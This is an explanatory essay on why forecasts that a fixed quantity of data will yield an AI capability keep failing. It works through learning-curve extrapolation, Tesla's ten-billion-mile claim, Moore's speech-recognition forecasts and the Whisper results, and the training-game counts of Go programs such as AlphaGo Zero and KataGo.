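# Why forecasts that a fixed amount of data will produce an AI capability keep failing

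## What a data threshold claims and where the number comes from

In January 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe driving without human supervision needs roughly ten billion miles of training data. *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, Teslarati's news report on the post, gives the figure without a derivation.

Forecasts of this form are common because machine-learning systems get their abilities from examples, such as recorded speech, labelled pictures, finished games or written text. A program adjusts its parameters, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. More examples usually make the system better, so people who plan or pay for one want to know how many are enough. A *data threshold* is a quantity of data or training that a forecaster calls enough, or necessary, for some ability. The *milestone* is that ability, together with the test that would show it.

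Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022) give a well-specified data threshold in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. They trained an image classifier on increasingly large subsets of ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The classifier needed 900,000 photographs to label 67 percent of its test pictures correctly. Because the model, training method, kind of data and test are all specified, another laboratory could repeat the experiment and get a different answer. Musk's figure of ten billion miles does not come with a comparable level of performance.

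### Learning, proof and saturation

Forecasters use the same units, such as miles, hours or words, for three different claims. A learning threshold is the amount of data after which a system will have a skill. A proof threshold is the amount of evidence after which an observer can be confident that the system has the skill. A saturation point is the amount of data beyond which more doesn't help.

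The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how rare the dangerous failures are and how sure the regulator wants to be, and hardly at all on how the system learned. A car could drive perfectly from its first day and still need years on the road before anyone could prove that it did. According to Teslarati, Musk had earlier said that worldwide regulatory approval would require about six billion miles, which makes that figure a threshold for proof rather than for learning. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) nevertheless treats it as an earlier value of the same threshold.

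Saturation is a property of a particular model as much as of the data. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained speech recognisers of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours. One with 6 million kept going until about 860 hours, and larger ones went further still. Somebody who had seen only the smallest model might have concluded that speech data lose their value after a week of listening. (Progress can also stop because the world has no more data to give, which is a claim about supply and has nothing to do with the model.)

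### From a learning curve to a number

The most credible source of a data threshold is a *learning curve*, a plot of a system's error against the amount of data it was trained on. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines this error as the average on new examples, over many possible training sets of the same size. To measure such curves, the Baidu group shuffled each data set and cut it into subsets, starting at about 0.1 percent of the whole and roughly doubling each time. They searched for the best model size for each subset and scored every model on the same held-out examples. The work took about 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

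The horizontal axis measures only fresh data. A program that goes through the same thousand hours of speech ten times has had ten thousand hours of practice but only a thousand hours of data. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) distinguishes how much experience a learner needs from how many repetitions and how much computing it needs, and warns that people often mix them up.

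With very little data a model does no better than guessing. In the Baidu experiments image classifiers stayed near chance until they had about 25 pictures of each kind of object. After that the error usually falls along a curve close to this one:

E = a × n^(−b) + c

Here E is the error and n is the amount of data. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the *exponent* b sets how fast the error falls as data grow. The *error floor* c is the error that would remain with unlimited data, given the same model and method. Part of it comes from real ambiguity or wrong labels in the data, and part from the limits of the model. A curve of this shape is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor always divides the reducible part of the error, E − c, by another fixed factor.

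To turn the curve into a threshold, a forecaster picks a target error E and solves for n. Subtracting c, dividing by a and raising both sides to the power −1/b gives

n = (a / (E − c))^(1/b)

If the target lies at or below the floor, there is no solution, and no quantity of data will do. A forecaster who already knows the error E₀ at some amount n₀ can drop the constant a:

n / n₀ = ((E₀ − c) / (E − c))^(1/b)

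If the error has no floor, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times as much when b is 0.5 and 1,024 times as much when b is 0.1.

The amount of data a forecast calls for therefore depends heavily on which exponent applies. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that error typically falls with an exponent of 1/2 or 1 for models with a fixed number of parameters. On real tasks, the Baidu group measured exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The table compares the textbook values with some of the measured ones.

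| Task and measure of error | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error, with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook case, faster | 1 | 2 times |
| Textbook case, slower | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Images, right label not among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Images, single guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
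| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 36,000 times |

A planner who assumed the textbook 0.5 for translation would expect to need four times the data but would actually need 225 times. The two image rows come from the same models and photographs and differ only in the test, yet one requires more than twice as much extra data as the other. A threshold for "recognising images" therefore means little without a stated scoring method.

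The floor can matter as much as the exponent. If b is 0.5 and there is no floor, a system needs 4 times the data to cut its error from 10 percent to 5 percent. With a floor at 4 percent, the reducible error has to fall from 6 percentage points to 1, which takes 36 times the data. With a floor at 5 percent, no amount of data is enough to reach the target.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used this method to calculate thresholds. They collected the accuracy that experts wanted in five tasks and used the measured curves to estimate how much data each would need. They calculated that cutting an image classifier's error from 19.4 to 5 percent would take 81 times the data then in use, or 103 million images. Cutting translation errors from 28 to 12 percent, a smaller proportional improvement, would take 750 times the data. Across the five tasks, the multiples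 ranged from 33 to 971.

These projections are unusually open about their inputs, which makes a weakness easy to see. The formula the group solved had no floor, yet some of the targets were close to where a floor should be. For next-word prediction, the group aimed to reduce the loss (the model's average surprise at each word) from 3.37 units to 2.48, which they put near the estimated lower bound for English text. The bare power law gives 100 times the data. If the floor is just under the target, the last part of the reduction would take far more data than that. The 36,000 in the table has the same flaw to a greater degree, since half of 3.37 is well below the estimated bound.

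Novikov's simplest model explains the exponent by the distribution of situations in the task. A learner masters a situation the first time it occurs, and the error is the chance that the next situation is a new one. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially, much faster than any power law. If there is instead a *long tail*, very many kinds of event that are each rare but together matter, and the k-th most common situation occurs in proportion to 1/k^(1+β), the error follows a power law with exponent β/(1+β). So β = 1 gives an exponent of 0.5, and β = 1/9, a much heavier tail, gives 0.1. The model leaves out generalisation from one situation to another, which is most of what makes modern systems useful. However, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also supports the idea that the exponent depends on the task, because it predicts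 the exponent for language models from statistical properties of the text alone.

Musk's post also gave a long tail as the reason for the ten billion miles. A long tail is a good reason to expect slow progress, but you can't calculate ten billion or any other figure from it without an exponent, a starting error and a target.

Even a carefully fitted curve is an unreliable basis for deciding how much data to buy. Viering and Loog consider the power law only a good candidate among several possible shapes, and Lucas and colleagues found that small errors in predicted accuracy become large errors in the predicted amount of data.

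### Thresholds without a curve

Many forecasters have no curve to extrapolate and take the number from elsewhere, often from human learners. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, estimated that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an eighty-year-old about 150,000. The adult part of the estimate assumes two hours of listening in conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day, and Moore calls it very rough. A figure like this shows that some learner can manage on that much speech, but it does not give the exponent of a machine's learning curve. The comparison is also imperfect because a child hears words while watching the events they refer to. Moore compared the lifetime figure with an extrapolated curve to show how much more speech the machines of the day would need than a person, and did not use it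 as a threshold.

The number can also come from the amount of data used to train a system that already works. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train large vision-language models. The largest reported set of robot data held about one year. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) concluded that at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot built on a "ChatGPT-sized set of robot data" is 100,000 years away.

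The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that folding a towel takes as many hours of examples as writing an essay. Nobody has measured that. It might take fewer, since a robot doesn't need to know any history, or more, since contact and friction are hard to learn from pictures. The collection rate can also change. Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. Those data are narrow, but the editorial's main proposal is to put such robots to work so that they collect more, and more varied, data. The editorial as a whole argues for changing the collection rate, and the 100,000 years is how long collection would take if the rate stayed the same.

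Some thresholds, including Musk's, are round numbers with no stated derivation. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) points out that Musk's post was about the prospects of a rival, the chipmaker Nvidia. That context may explain more about the figure than any calculation does. A round number can still be the honest judgement of somebody who has seen the internal data. But when it turns out wrong, outsiders cannot tell which assumption failed, and the next round number is no more reliable.

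### What counts as failure

A forecast that some quantity of data is enough fails if a developer reaches that quantity without reaching the milestone, while a forecast that the quantity is needed fails if somebody reaches the milestone with far less. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla's supervised fleet passed ten billion miles in early May 2026, and that in October the company was planning unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the second quarter of 2027. Ten billion miles were therefore not enough, but Musk's word was "needed", and Tesla's wait is not evidence against that claim.

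The size of the error matters too. Thresholds for the same ability can differ by factors of a thousand, so a 30 percent error is too small to count against a forecast. Even under good conditions, when extrapolating from 600,000 images to 900,000, the curves that Lucas and colleagues fitted misjudged the requirement by 120,000 to 310,000 images. A forecast within a factor of two or three of the true quantity deserves credit, while one that is off by a factor of ten or more in either direction has failed. If the forecaster named no test, the forecast may be impossible to judge. For example, the plan that Lambert describes covers only cars inside the zones of Tesla's own taxi service, and people will disagree about whether that is the ability Musk meant.

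Some forecasts apply only under certain conditions. Moore wrote about "current techniques" and said that progress required a change of approach that would alter the slope of the curve. Goldberg wrote about current collection rates. If a new method reaches the milestone with a fraction of the data, it does not refute a forecast about the old method. A fair test would train the old system on the larger quantity of data. Hardly anyone pays to do that with an obsolete system, so many conditional forecasts go untested.

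A data threshold can depend heavily on the condition "with current methods." In their 2017 experiments, Hestness and colleagues found that better model designs lowered the constant a but didn't change the exponent b. With b at 0.1 and no error floor, halving a reduces error as much as collecting about a thousand times more data. A forecaster who states the condition excludes such improvements and so isn't predicting when the milestone will arrive. Someone who repeats the number without the condition is making that prediction and should be judged on it.

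## Speech recognition and the forecast of up to ten million hours

Around 2000, speech-recognition engineers liked to say "There's no data like more data." Most of their programs used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with its own probabilities of producing particular sounds. The programs estimated those probabilities from transcribed recordings and outperformed programs that relied on phoneticians' knowledge. Extra recordings almost always lowered the *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. So researchers who had asked for 50 hours of speech later asked for 500, and then 5,000.

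In a 2003 paper, Roger Moore, then at the British company 20/20 Speech, estimated how much speech people hear in a lifetime and tried to estimate how many hours of speech a machine would need to match a human listener. His highest figure for the machine was ten million hours.

### A straight line against the logarithm of hours

Few laboratories had published error rates for different amounts of training data, but Moore found some in two papers on broadcast news by Lamel, Gauvain and Adda. In 2000 they used an existing recogniser to transcribe news programmes and trained new models on its output, with or without closed captions to filter out mistakes. In 2002 they compared training on machine-made transcripts with training on human ones. With human transcripts, the error rate was 33.3 percent for one hour of training speech, 20.7 percent for 33 hours and 18.0 percent for 123 hours.

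When Moore plotted the error rates against the logarithm of the hours, the points lay close to straight lines. Such a line, unlike a power law, means that each tenfold increase in data cuts the error rate by the same number of percentage points. Moore extended the lines until the error rate was close to zero, which took 600,000 to 800,000 hours for the 2002 results and 3 to 10 million for the 2000 results. By his estimates of how much speech people hear, the machines would need between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of it. Trained on only as much speech as a ten-year-old has heard, they would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong.

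These systems learned from text as well as speech, so a threshold in hours of speech leaves out part of the data they used. The text trained a language model, a component that learns which words tend to follow which. With 135 hours of machine-transcribed speech, the 2002 system had an error rate of 23.4 percent when its language model had learned from more than a billion words, and 37.4 percent when it had learned from 1.8 million.

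### Other curves through the same measurements

Two of the measurements with human transcripts, at 33 and 123 hours, are enough to redo the extrapolation. The drop for each tenfold increase in data is

(20.7 − 18.0) / log₁₀(123/33) ≈ 4.73 percentage points

so the line reaches zero at

123 × 10^(18.0/4.73) ≈ 790,000 hours

which is inside Moore's range. But zero is a stricter target than human performance. For the human side Moore relied on Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, who had collected results on six kinds of speech and found that machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people. On telephone conversations the figures were 43 percent for a machine and 4 percent for human transcribers. If 4 percent is the target, the line gives about 110,000 hours, which is less than one lifetime of listening. (People do better than that on carefully read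 news, so 4 percent is only a convenient stand-in for human accuracy on broadcasts.)

A straight line can't be the right shape for long, because at ten million hours this one gives an error rate of minus 5 percent. A power law with no error floor through the same two points has an exponent of

b = ln(20.7/18.0) / ln(123/33) ≈ 0.1062

and the hours needed for 4 percent are

123 × (18.0/4)^(1/0.1062) ≈ 170 million

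A curve with a floor, E = 23.1 × n^(−0.225) + 10.2, where E is the error in percent and n is the hours of speech, comes within 0.1 points of all four measurements from 1 to 123 hours. On that curve, no amount of speech brings the error below 10.2 percent.

| Curve | Hours for 4 percent error | Hours for zero error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against the logarithm of hours | 110,000 | 790,000 |
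| Power law with no floor | 170 million | never |
| Power law with a floor of 10.2 percent | never | never |

The close fit of the last curve proves little, since it has three adjustable numbers and only four data points to match, but the measurements are evidence against the straight line. Between 12 minutes and one hour of speech, the error fell by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. Between 1 and 33 hours the rate was 8 points, and between 33 and 123 hours it was 5. Because the gains were already shrinking, Moore's enormous figures were probably too low for the methods of 2002.

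Moore used the ten-million-hour figure to argue for a new approach that would change the slope of the line, not to propose that anyone collect that much data. He was blunter in an earlier version of the paper, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), where he called for "more structured models" and suggested that researchers might be squandering the data they had. Dusan and Rabiner, in *On Integrating Insights from Human Speech Perception into Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe a field divided between a large group who thought that matching human performance would take new discoveries and a more conservative group who thought that much more data would be enough.

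### Two thousand hours of telephone calls

Thirteen years after Moore's paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. The team had trained it on about 2,000 hours of calls, roughly as much speech as a three-year-old has heard by Moore's estimate. They used a standard American test set with two parts, Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The system's error rate was 5.8 percent on Switchboard and 11.0 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.9 and 11.3 percent for the transcribers.

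The team measured human error rates themselves because they doubted the commonly quoted figure of 4 percent, which they traced to a "personal communication". They added the test recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without telling the transcribers. One person typed out each recording and another corrected the result. This measures professionals on an ordinary working day, and a fair objection is that people can do better when they take more time.

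IBM's researchers made that objection using their own measurements of human error. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that three transcribers went over the same recordings several times, and a senior transcriber then checked their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. IBM's system, trained on 1,975 hours of speech, had error rates of 5.5 and 10.3 percent. It came close to the best transcriber on Switchboard but made about 50 percent more errors on CallHome, where the IBM group called parity "a distant dream".

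They also explained why the Switchboard test made the machines look better than they were. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. Only 15 of the 1,975 training hours were CallHome calls.

The two machines were about equally good, so the teams disagreed mostly about how accurately people transcribe speech. A milestone of "human accuracy" therefore needs to be defined by which people are tested, how long they may spend and what kind of speech they hear. Both teams' results suggest that 2,000 hours were enough to match a professional working at normal speed, at least on conversations like those in the training data. That is at most one three-hundredth of Moore's lowest figure for near-zero error. It is also far below the 110,000 hours that the straight line gives for 4 percent error on broadcast news, which had been easier for machines.

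Much of the improvement came from new methods. The Microsoft group tested one neural network with different amounts of speech and different language models. With 300 hours of speech and a traditional language model, which counts short sequences of words, the network had an error rate of 10.0 percent on Switchboard. Training on the full 2,000 hours reduced this to 8.6 percent. With only 300 hours of speech but with neural language models added, the error rate was 7.7 percent, so improving the language model helped more than increasing the speech nearly sevenfold.

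With both improvements the error was 6.6 percent, and the team reduced it to 5.8 percent by combining the outputs of several networks. If the gain from 300 to 2,000 hours had continued as a power law, lowering the error from 6.6 to 5.8 percent with data alone would have taken about 10,000 hours.

### Ten minutes of transcripts

Children learn to understand speech without transcripts, as Moore pointed out. Most recognisers needed somebody to write down every word of the training material.

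In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) at Facebook split training into learning from sound and learning from transcripts. Their program first went through 53,200 hours of audiobooks without any text. They hid about half of each recording, and for every hidden moment the program had to tell the true sound from 100 wrong ones taken from elsewhere in the same recording. This exercise needs no human labels and forces the program to learn which sounds go together. The team then trained it on transcribed speech in the usual way.

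Ten minutes of transcripts, covering 48 short recordings, were enough to reach an error rate of 4.8 percent on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings, and 8.2 percent on the harder part. A language model trained on text helped here too. With 960 hours of transcripts, 5,760 times as much, the error rates fell to 1.8 and 3.3 percent.

Whether this is a small or a large amount of data depends on what one counts. The transcribed speech required had dropped from thousands of hours to minutes, but the program had been trained on five times as much audio as a ten-year-old has heard. If someone had forecast in 2003 that good recognition needs tens of thousands of hours, the same result could be used to show that the forecast was right or wrong, unless it had specified transcribed speech.

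The choice of test matters even more. An earlier study had put human error on the clean LibriSpeech recordings at 5.8 percent, so by that measure ten minutes of transcripts were enough for better-than-human recognition. But in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) tested a wav2vec 2.0 model with a 2.7 percent error rate on those recordings on 13 other collections of English speech. Its error rate averaged 29.3 percent across them and was 28.3 percent on Switchboard.

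They explain this by the different conditions under which people and machines take such tests. The machine has usually practised on recordings from the same collection, while the person has not, so the test measures how well the machine handles familiar material. Ten minutes, or even 960 hours, could be enough for audiobooks but far too little for speech in general.

### From 680,000 hours to five million

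Radford and colleagues gathered a broad collection of 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. It included 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English translations. They filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, but accepted that many of the rest would be imperfect. They used a standard neural network so that they would not confuse the effect of the data with improvements in the model. They tested the resulting model, Whisper, only on datasets it had not been trained on.

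Over the same 13 collections, the best Whisper model had an average error rate of 12.8 percent, less than half that of the wav2vec 2.0 model that had matched it on clean audiobooks. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, its error rate was within a fraction of a percentage point of those of four professional transcription services. A fifth service, whose transcribers had help from a computer, had an error rate 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's.

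The size of the collection falls between the 600,000 and 800,000 hours at which Moore's lines from the 2002 results approached zero, but Whisper's errors did not approach zero. They ranged from 2.7 percent on clean audiobooks to 36.4 percent on meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Despite being trained on hundreds of thousands of hours of mixed audio, Whisper had an error rate of 13.8 percent on Switchboard, more than twice the rate Microsoft had reported with 2,000 hours of matching calls, although the two teams scored their transcripts differently.

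Whisper also provides a much longer learning curve than Moore had. Radford and colleagues trained the same medium-sized model on growing portions of the data and averaged its errors over 12 English test sets.

| Hours of training audio, all languages | English word error rate, percent |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 |

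These points bend sharply when plotted against the logarithm of hours. The first doubling of data removed 10.9 percentage points of error, and the last doubling in the table removed 1.4. The final step, to 12.5 times as much data, removed only 1.0. A straight line through the first two rows predicts perfect recognition at about 24,000 hours, close to where the model still made more than 12 percent errors. A line through the last two rows predicts it at about 50 quadrillion hours. Both predictions are meaningless, but they come from the same method that produced the forecast of ten million hours.

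Radford and colleagues suggest that the curve may have flattened because the model was too small or trained too briefly to benefit from the full collection, or because speech recognition was running out of gains from data. Error on English may also have been near the minimum that unclear speech and faulty reference transcripts allow. Other languages had more room to improve. Across languages, the error halved for every 16-fold increase in training speech, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.25. With the exponent of 0.106 from the old broadcast-news points, the same gain would require almost 700 times the data. This looks like the change of slope that Moore had asked for, although it comes from comparing languages within one model rather than from a learning curve for one language.

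OpenAI then increased the data again. According to OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, the description published with the model, the newer version was trained on one million hours of audio with loosely matched transcripts and four million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed. It made 10 to 20 percent fewer errors than its predecessor. Lamel's team had earlier used the same technique of training on machine-made transcripts, with a hundred-odd hours of news.

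*Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) compared native listeners of British English with several speech recognisers. Both heard sentences mixed with either steady noise at the frequencies of speech or the background sound of a pub, and some of the sentences were spoken through face masks. The large Whisper model did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where they did equally well. The listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper in every condition.

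The University of Zurich's news article about the study, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, reports that the small Whisper was trained on over 75 years of audio and the winning model on over 500 years, whereas Chodroff notes that people reach this level in "just a handful of years".

The experiment does not establish the 500 years as a threshold. The winning model had about 20 times as many parameters as the small one and seven times the data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nobody has shown that a large model with one million hours would have done worse than the listeners. The five million hours also cover many languages, most of which are of little use for recognizing English speech in a pub.

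Whisper and the listeners also made different kinds of errors, so the result doesn't establish that machines now recognize speech the way people do. When the listeners were unsure, they tended to write down fragments of the sentence, while Whisper was more likely to fill the gaps with fluent but wrong words. Kim, Chernyak and colleagues found much the same with non-native speakers in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*. Whisper was at least as accurate as the listeners, but the content of its answers was quite different from theirs.

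Dictation systems still have trouble in some conditions, such as whispering. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current systems and found error rates of 0.8 to 2.5 percent on normal speech, but four of the systems left out 26 to 32 percent of whispered words. The others left out at most 3 percent. Some of the missing words may never have reached the recogniser, because the software around it first decides whether anyone is speaking. More training speech would not recover words lost this way.

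### How well Moore's forecast did

Moore estimated that the techniques of 2002 would need three to ten million hours of speech to make almost no errors on broadcast news. People who remember only "ten million hours" will count the forecast as a failure, since machines matched working transcribers on telephone calls with about 2,000. Others might call it a success because the model that won in noise used five million hours, but that figure falls within Moore's range by coincidence, since he was estimating something else.

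Nobody trained one of those old recognisers on millions of hours of speech, so the forecast remains untested. The flattening in Moore's data suggests that the old systems would have done worse than he calculated.

Much of his practical advice holds up. Parity came after a change of method, as he said it would have to. Wav2vec 2.0 fits his advice especially well, because it learns far more from each transcribed hour. His earlier hope for more structured models was less accurate, since Whisper has no special components for the structure of speech and OpenAI improved it largely by training it on more audio. The camp that Dusan and Rabiner called conservative was also partly right, although the additional data proved useful only after neural networks had replaced the models of the time.

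Moore also polled attendees at a leading speech-recognition workshop in 1997 and 2003, and reported their answers in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (2005). He asked when machines would equal the average human transcriber. The average answer was 2046 in the first poll and 2039 in the second, but 9 percent of the first group and 19 percent of the second said never.

A few extreme answers, such as the year 3827, pull these averages far into the future. Across all questions, respondents' average dates clustered about ten years ahead in both polls, though the polls were six years apart. One participant answered "in 10 years" to every item and added that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain so for another 25. Moore and Marxer (2023) report in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* that the survey has continued every six years.

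The 2003 poll also asked when most recognisers would completely abandon two methods that Whisper does not use. For hidden Markov models, 41 percent of respondents said never, and for language models that count short word sequences, 47 percent did.

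## Go and the number of games a program needs

Moore could extrapolate towards zero errors because speech recognisers learned from recordings, and the number of hours was known. Go programmers of the 1990s had little training data to measure because they wrote most of the knowledge into their programs by hand. David Fotland, an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, gave his program The Many Faces of Go about 1,100 patterns and some 200 strategic concepts, such as attacking a weak group. People therefore made forecasts about Go in terms of years or search speed, and very rarely in terms of numbers of games.

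In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) explained why Go was much harder for programs than chess, at which IBM's computer Deep Blue had just beaten the world champion. A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from on average and a Go player about 200, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster in Go. A chess program can also roughly judge a position by adding up the values of the pieces, but this doesn't work in Go, where a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Experts judge whether a group will live by recognising patterns they find hard to put into rules.

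### From a hundred years to a trillion positions per second

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told the newspaper that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. He was judging by the programs of the day, which a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat after a few months. Fotland called brute-force search, in which a program examines every continuation as far ahead as it can, "completely and utterly worthless for Go". Less than 19 years later, a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

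Early forecasts about chess had been wrong in the other direction. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat the best players within ten years, but it took forty. Measurements later gave a better basis for forecasting. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs played versions of his chess machine Belle against one another, each looking a different distance ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of Deep Blue, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that searching one ply deeper, or one more move by one player, made a program 200 to 300 rating points stronger.

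That is enough for a rough forecast. A keen tournament player had a rating of about 1,500 and the world champion about 2,900, so a program at the lower level needed five to seven more plies to match the champion. With the standard method of skipping hopeless moves, each ply multiplies the positions to examine by about six, so the program would need between 5,000 and 340,000 times as much search. The range is wide, but it comes from a measured curve, and the start and the target are on the same scale. Hsu considered the extrapolation partly right. Chess programs did keep improving as they searched deeper, though some of the later gains came from judging positions better and choosing which lines to follow.

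In 2007 Hsu applied the same reasoning to Go and predicted that brute force could produce a world-champion machine within ten years. He calculated that newer ways of discarding moves would let a machine as fast as Deep Blue look 12 plies ahead in Go. The remaining difficulty was judging the position at the end of each line, because working out which stones would survive might require examining another thousand to a million positions. Deep Blue had examined 200 million positions per second. Hsu expected a hundredfold gain from better chips, another from running 480 of them together and a third from ten years of progress in hardware, for a total of more than 100 trillion positions per second. His "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough.

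Hsu was right about the date. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee in March 2016 and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, but not by brute force. While producing its training games, the later version AlphaGo Zero examined 1,600 positions in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 per second, which is 250 million times fewer than Hsu's trillion. DeepMind's programs needed so few because a neural network identified promising moves and estimated who was winning. Hsu had correctly identified judging positions as the main obstacle, but he expected more search to overcome it.

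His forecast of a trillion positions per second remains untested because nobody built the machine. He still deserves more credit than the many specialists who expected a longer wait. An alternative to brute force was already making progress in 2007, when Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported on a new algorithm that could take on strong human players. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) said that most Go researchers outside DeepMind still did not expect a champion-level program soon. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), published two months before the match with Lee, said experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years.

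### How many games the programs played

DeepMind first trained a network in AlphaGo to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games between people. AlphaGo then learned from *self-play*, or games against itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero, a version that also learned chess and shogi, is trained. The network starts with random parameters. For each position, it gives every move a probability and estimates the result of the game. A search uses those numbers to explore 800 continuations and picks a move that is usually better than the network's own choice. After the game, the program adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the actual result more closely. The improved network then guides the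 search in the next games.

Other groups copied the method. Facebook built ELF OpenGo, volunteers built Leela Zero, and David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street built KataGo. The table compares the number of games each program trained on with the 50,000 or so that Lee has probably played in his life.

| Program | Training games | Multiple of Lee's lifetime games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | about 30 million by self-play, plus 30 million human positions | 600 |
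| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 29 million | 580 |
| AlphaZero | 21 million | 420 |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 million | 400 |
| Leela Zero | no comparable count, because it also learned from games by ELF's networks | |
| KataGo, first main run | 4.2 million | 84 |

The estimate of 50,000 comes from a survey that also contains the closest thing to a forecast in games. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers in 2016 when a program would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The median answer was 17.6 years, or about 2034. The question fixed the amount of data and the researchers estimated the date, so their answers can eventually be checked. KataGo's first run was still far from the milestone.

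The comparison with Lee makes people look somewhat more data-efficient than they are. A professional also studies other people's games and learns from teachers who pass on centuries of strategy, whereas KataGo began with random moves. But KataGo examined hundreds of possible continuations before many of its moves, and those are not included in the table's game counts.

### Seventeen hundred years on one graphics card

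In October 2017, two days after DeepMind published its results with AlphaGo Zero, the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto worked out what it would cost to repeat them at home. Pascutto (2017), in *Zero performance*, a message to a computer-Go mailing list, timed a copy of the network on a good consumer graphics card. Each move took 9.3 seconds, compared with 0.4 for DeepMind. With about 200 moves in a game and 29 million games, the total was

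9.3 × 200 × 29,000,000 ≈ 54 billion seconds ≈ 1,700 years

Pascutto hoped to share the work, but expected only 10 volunteers, or 80 with a lot of luck. Even with their help, the work would take 20 to 170 years. He asked the list to tell him that he had missed a factor of 100 somewhere.

The arithmetic correctly gave the computation needed to repeat DeepMind's whole run, but other members of the list pointed out that a strong program might need much less. Álvaro Begué suggested a smaller network, which would take about an eighth of the computation to run. Pascutto added that 400 positions per move might do instead of 1,600, and that the two changes together would cut the computation by a factor of 32. A few hours after his first message, he thought that ten people could get some results in a few months. Another programmer replied that anyone content with professional strength could train for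 half as long as DeepMind.

DeepMind's own results show that a program could beat the best people after far fewer than 29 million games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero overtook that version after 8 of its 34 hours of training, Silver and colleagues report. If it played at a steady pace, it had played about 5 million games by then. The total for a successful run is specific to the developers' method. It also depends on when they chose to stop, so it can be several times what the milestone required.

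Pascutto then started Leela Zero. The project's introduction says that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, but that a shared effort starting on a smaller scale would need less time. A reader who remembers only the 1,700 years will mistake it for a requirement, which the project never stated.

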